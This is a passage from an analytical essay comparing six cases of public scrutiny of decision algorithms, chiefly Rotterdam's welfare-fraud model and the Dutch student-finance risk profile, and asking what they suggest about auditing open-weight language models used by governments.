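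*Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes two tests that Braun, Constantaras and colleagues ran using both the model and the data. The first compared how often people from different groups scored in the top tenth. If 15% of women and 5% of men did, women would be overrepresented. But the women in the data might also be younger or poorer than the men, and those differences could explain the gap.

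For the second test, the reporters made two copies of the data. They changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left all else alone, and scored both. The model treats the sexes alike on this test if

P(high risk | woman, other facts) = P(high risk | man, other facts)

The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people with money problems and people with poor Dutch. Braun and colleagues treat poor Dutch as a stand-in for ethnicity. The organisations challenging the French benefits model did not have the household data needed for the first test.

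The reporters had no data on how often inspectors found fraud in each group, so they could not establish whether women's higher scores reflected a real difference. The training data also came from past investigations and did not represent all recipients. Rotterdam itself had found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random, so if random checks caught 20 people in every 100, the model's would have caught 30. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at one of the performance charts, called it "essentially random guessing".

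van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the investigation. But the city had put it on hold in mid-2021, more than a year before it released the model file. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. The reporting may have made it harder for Rotterdam to bring the model back, but the audit came first.

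No one whom inspectors visited because of the model is known to have been compensated. A recipient who read the investigation in 2023 could learn that being a young mother had probably raised her score, but not what her score was. Even a high score would not have proved that the city was wrong to cut her benefits later.

### Checks on Dutch students

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used to pay a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed it while living at home, so from 2012 DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile scored students by type of course, age and distance from their parents' home. A young student on a vocational course who lived near her parents got a high score. Inspectors could then visit the address and speak to the neighbours. A student whom DUO judged to be cheating had to repay the money and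 often pay a fine.

The first sign of discrimination came from the accused students. In June 2023, the Dutch investigative platform Investico and its media partners reported that nearly all the students lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The clients of a few dozen lawyers are not a random sample, and students from some families may be more likely to appeal. Still, the pattern led the education minister to suspend the profile that month.

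Once the three factors were known, outsiders could see how the profile might produce such a pattern. It did not include origin, but students with a migration background might more often take vocational courses or live close to their parents. The size of the effect depended on how the factors combined among real students. DUO did not record students' origins, so Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO had asked to investigate, used figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which could link the students to population records. The figures showed that the profile selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others.

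The minister apologised in March 2024. That November the government set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students, or about 6,000 euros each on average. It decided to undo the old penalties as a group, so students did not have to show that they had lived at their address. The government accepted that some of those repaid may have broken the rules, because the method of choosing whom to check had been unlawful for all of them.

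The lawyers' clients and the population statistics therefore did more than disclosure of the rules to establish that there was harm to compensate. The disclosed rules explained the pattern and ruled out the simplest accusation, that DUO had entered students' origins into the profile.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Material, and who received it | Who analysed it | Who acted | What affected people received | Time |
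|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO | Documentation, to Civio; the code, by court order, but not by the end of 2025 | Civio | Supreme court | Nothing directly from the ruling | Seven years from request to ruling |
| FST | Code, to one defence team and later everyone | A defence expert | Federal judge | A chance to challenge evidence, case by case | Over five years of refusals before the first review |
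| Kidney formula | The formula, to everyone | Doctors and researchers | Professional bodies, then OPTN | Waiting time restored to 21,119 candidates | Over twenty years from publication to the ban |
| Liver score | Coefficients, to everyone | Transplant doctors and researchers | NHSBT, reviewing its own scheme | No known change for younger patients | Five years from the scheme's start to the Lancet dispute |
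| Rotterdam | Code, model file and, by accident, training data, to journalists | Official auditors, then journalists | The city | An end to the scoring; no known payments | Nearly two years to get the files, by which time the scoring had stopped |
| Dutch student checks | The three factors, to the press and public | Journalists, auditors and statisticians | Education minister | Repayment for over 10,000 students | 17 months from the first reports to the repayment decision |

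Only the kidney and liver formulas resemble published model weights, because anyone could study them without asking. In the other cases, someone had to sue, negotiate or complain before learning how the system worked. The FST case is the best evidence that access can expose a fault, and a single expert was enough to find it. Far more people benefited in the kidney case, but the formula's openness did not prompt the change.

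Every case involved an expert, though not always a software expert. Civio needed to know the subsidy rules, and the liver score's critics knew which patients were likely to die. Adams had to read code because the fault in FST was in a function that the laboratory had not described.

Whether analysts needed population data depended on the kind of fault. BOSCO's errors departed from the written subsidy rules, and FST's hidden function departed from the laboratory's published method, so an expert could find them by comparing two documents or reading the program. Unequal treatment of a group is harder to find this way unless the group appears in the formula, as race did in the kidney formula. In Rotterdam and in the student checks, analysts also needed data about the affected people, which came from an accidental leak in the first case and a statistics office in the second.

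In the cases where affected people received a remedy, a body with authority over the decision had acted. OPTN could order every transplant programme to search its own records, and the Dutch government could cancel thousands of penalties. Neither required patients or students to prove that the formula had harmed them personally. Similarly, Illinois residents could sue Clearview AI without showing that it had misidentified them. The Spanish and New York judges used their authority only to order the release of code, so an applicant refused by BOSCO or a prisoner convicted using FST evidence still had to bring a separate case.

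Organised claimants were a less consistent factor. Civio went to court in its own name rather than for a group of refused applicants, and the students first fought DUO one by one, though their lawyers could compare notes with reporters. Kidney patients had seats on a committee. In each case, someone could see that many complaints had the same cause, which is rarely possible for an individual with only their own letter.

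### How far the comparison reaches

Successes are probably overrepresented among these six cases, which became known because somebody obtained information, found a fault or won a ruling. If a town published a model and nobody looked at it, no lawsuit or newspaper article would record that. But a developer or agency that expects outsiders to read its formula may remove a bad input before anyone complains, and this list would miss that benefit of publication too.

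Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions. The student checks had press attention, population data and a minister willing to act, all within a year and a half. Any one of these might have been enough to change the decision, or all three might have been needed. Dutch politicians also had a strong reason to move quickly, because the state had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud in an earlier scandal over child benefits.

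The larger difficulty is applying the results to open-weight models. BOSCO follows fixed rules, and the kidney and liver calculations are formulas that fit on a few pages. Rotterdam's model, the most complex of the six, has 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, or at most 4,500 questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Rotterdam's model represented each person as a row of 315 entries, so reporters could run it on thousands of people and change one fact at a time. A language model given a claimant's letters has no fixed list of facts to vary.

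Analysis is getting cheaper, however. Adams reviewed FST in 2016, and a small team at Lighthouse Reports spent many months testing Rotterdam's model. A charity could now leave much of this work to AI, as Fox and colleagues did with the medical scribes, but it would still have to obtain the material.

Adams also had the code that the laboratory ran on defendants' samples, and the reporters had the model that Rotterdam had used to rank its residents. Someone who downloads the open-weight language model that a town uses would still need a judge to order the town to hand over whatever it had added to the model before they had access equivalent to Adams's.
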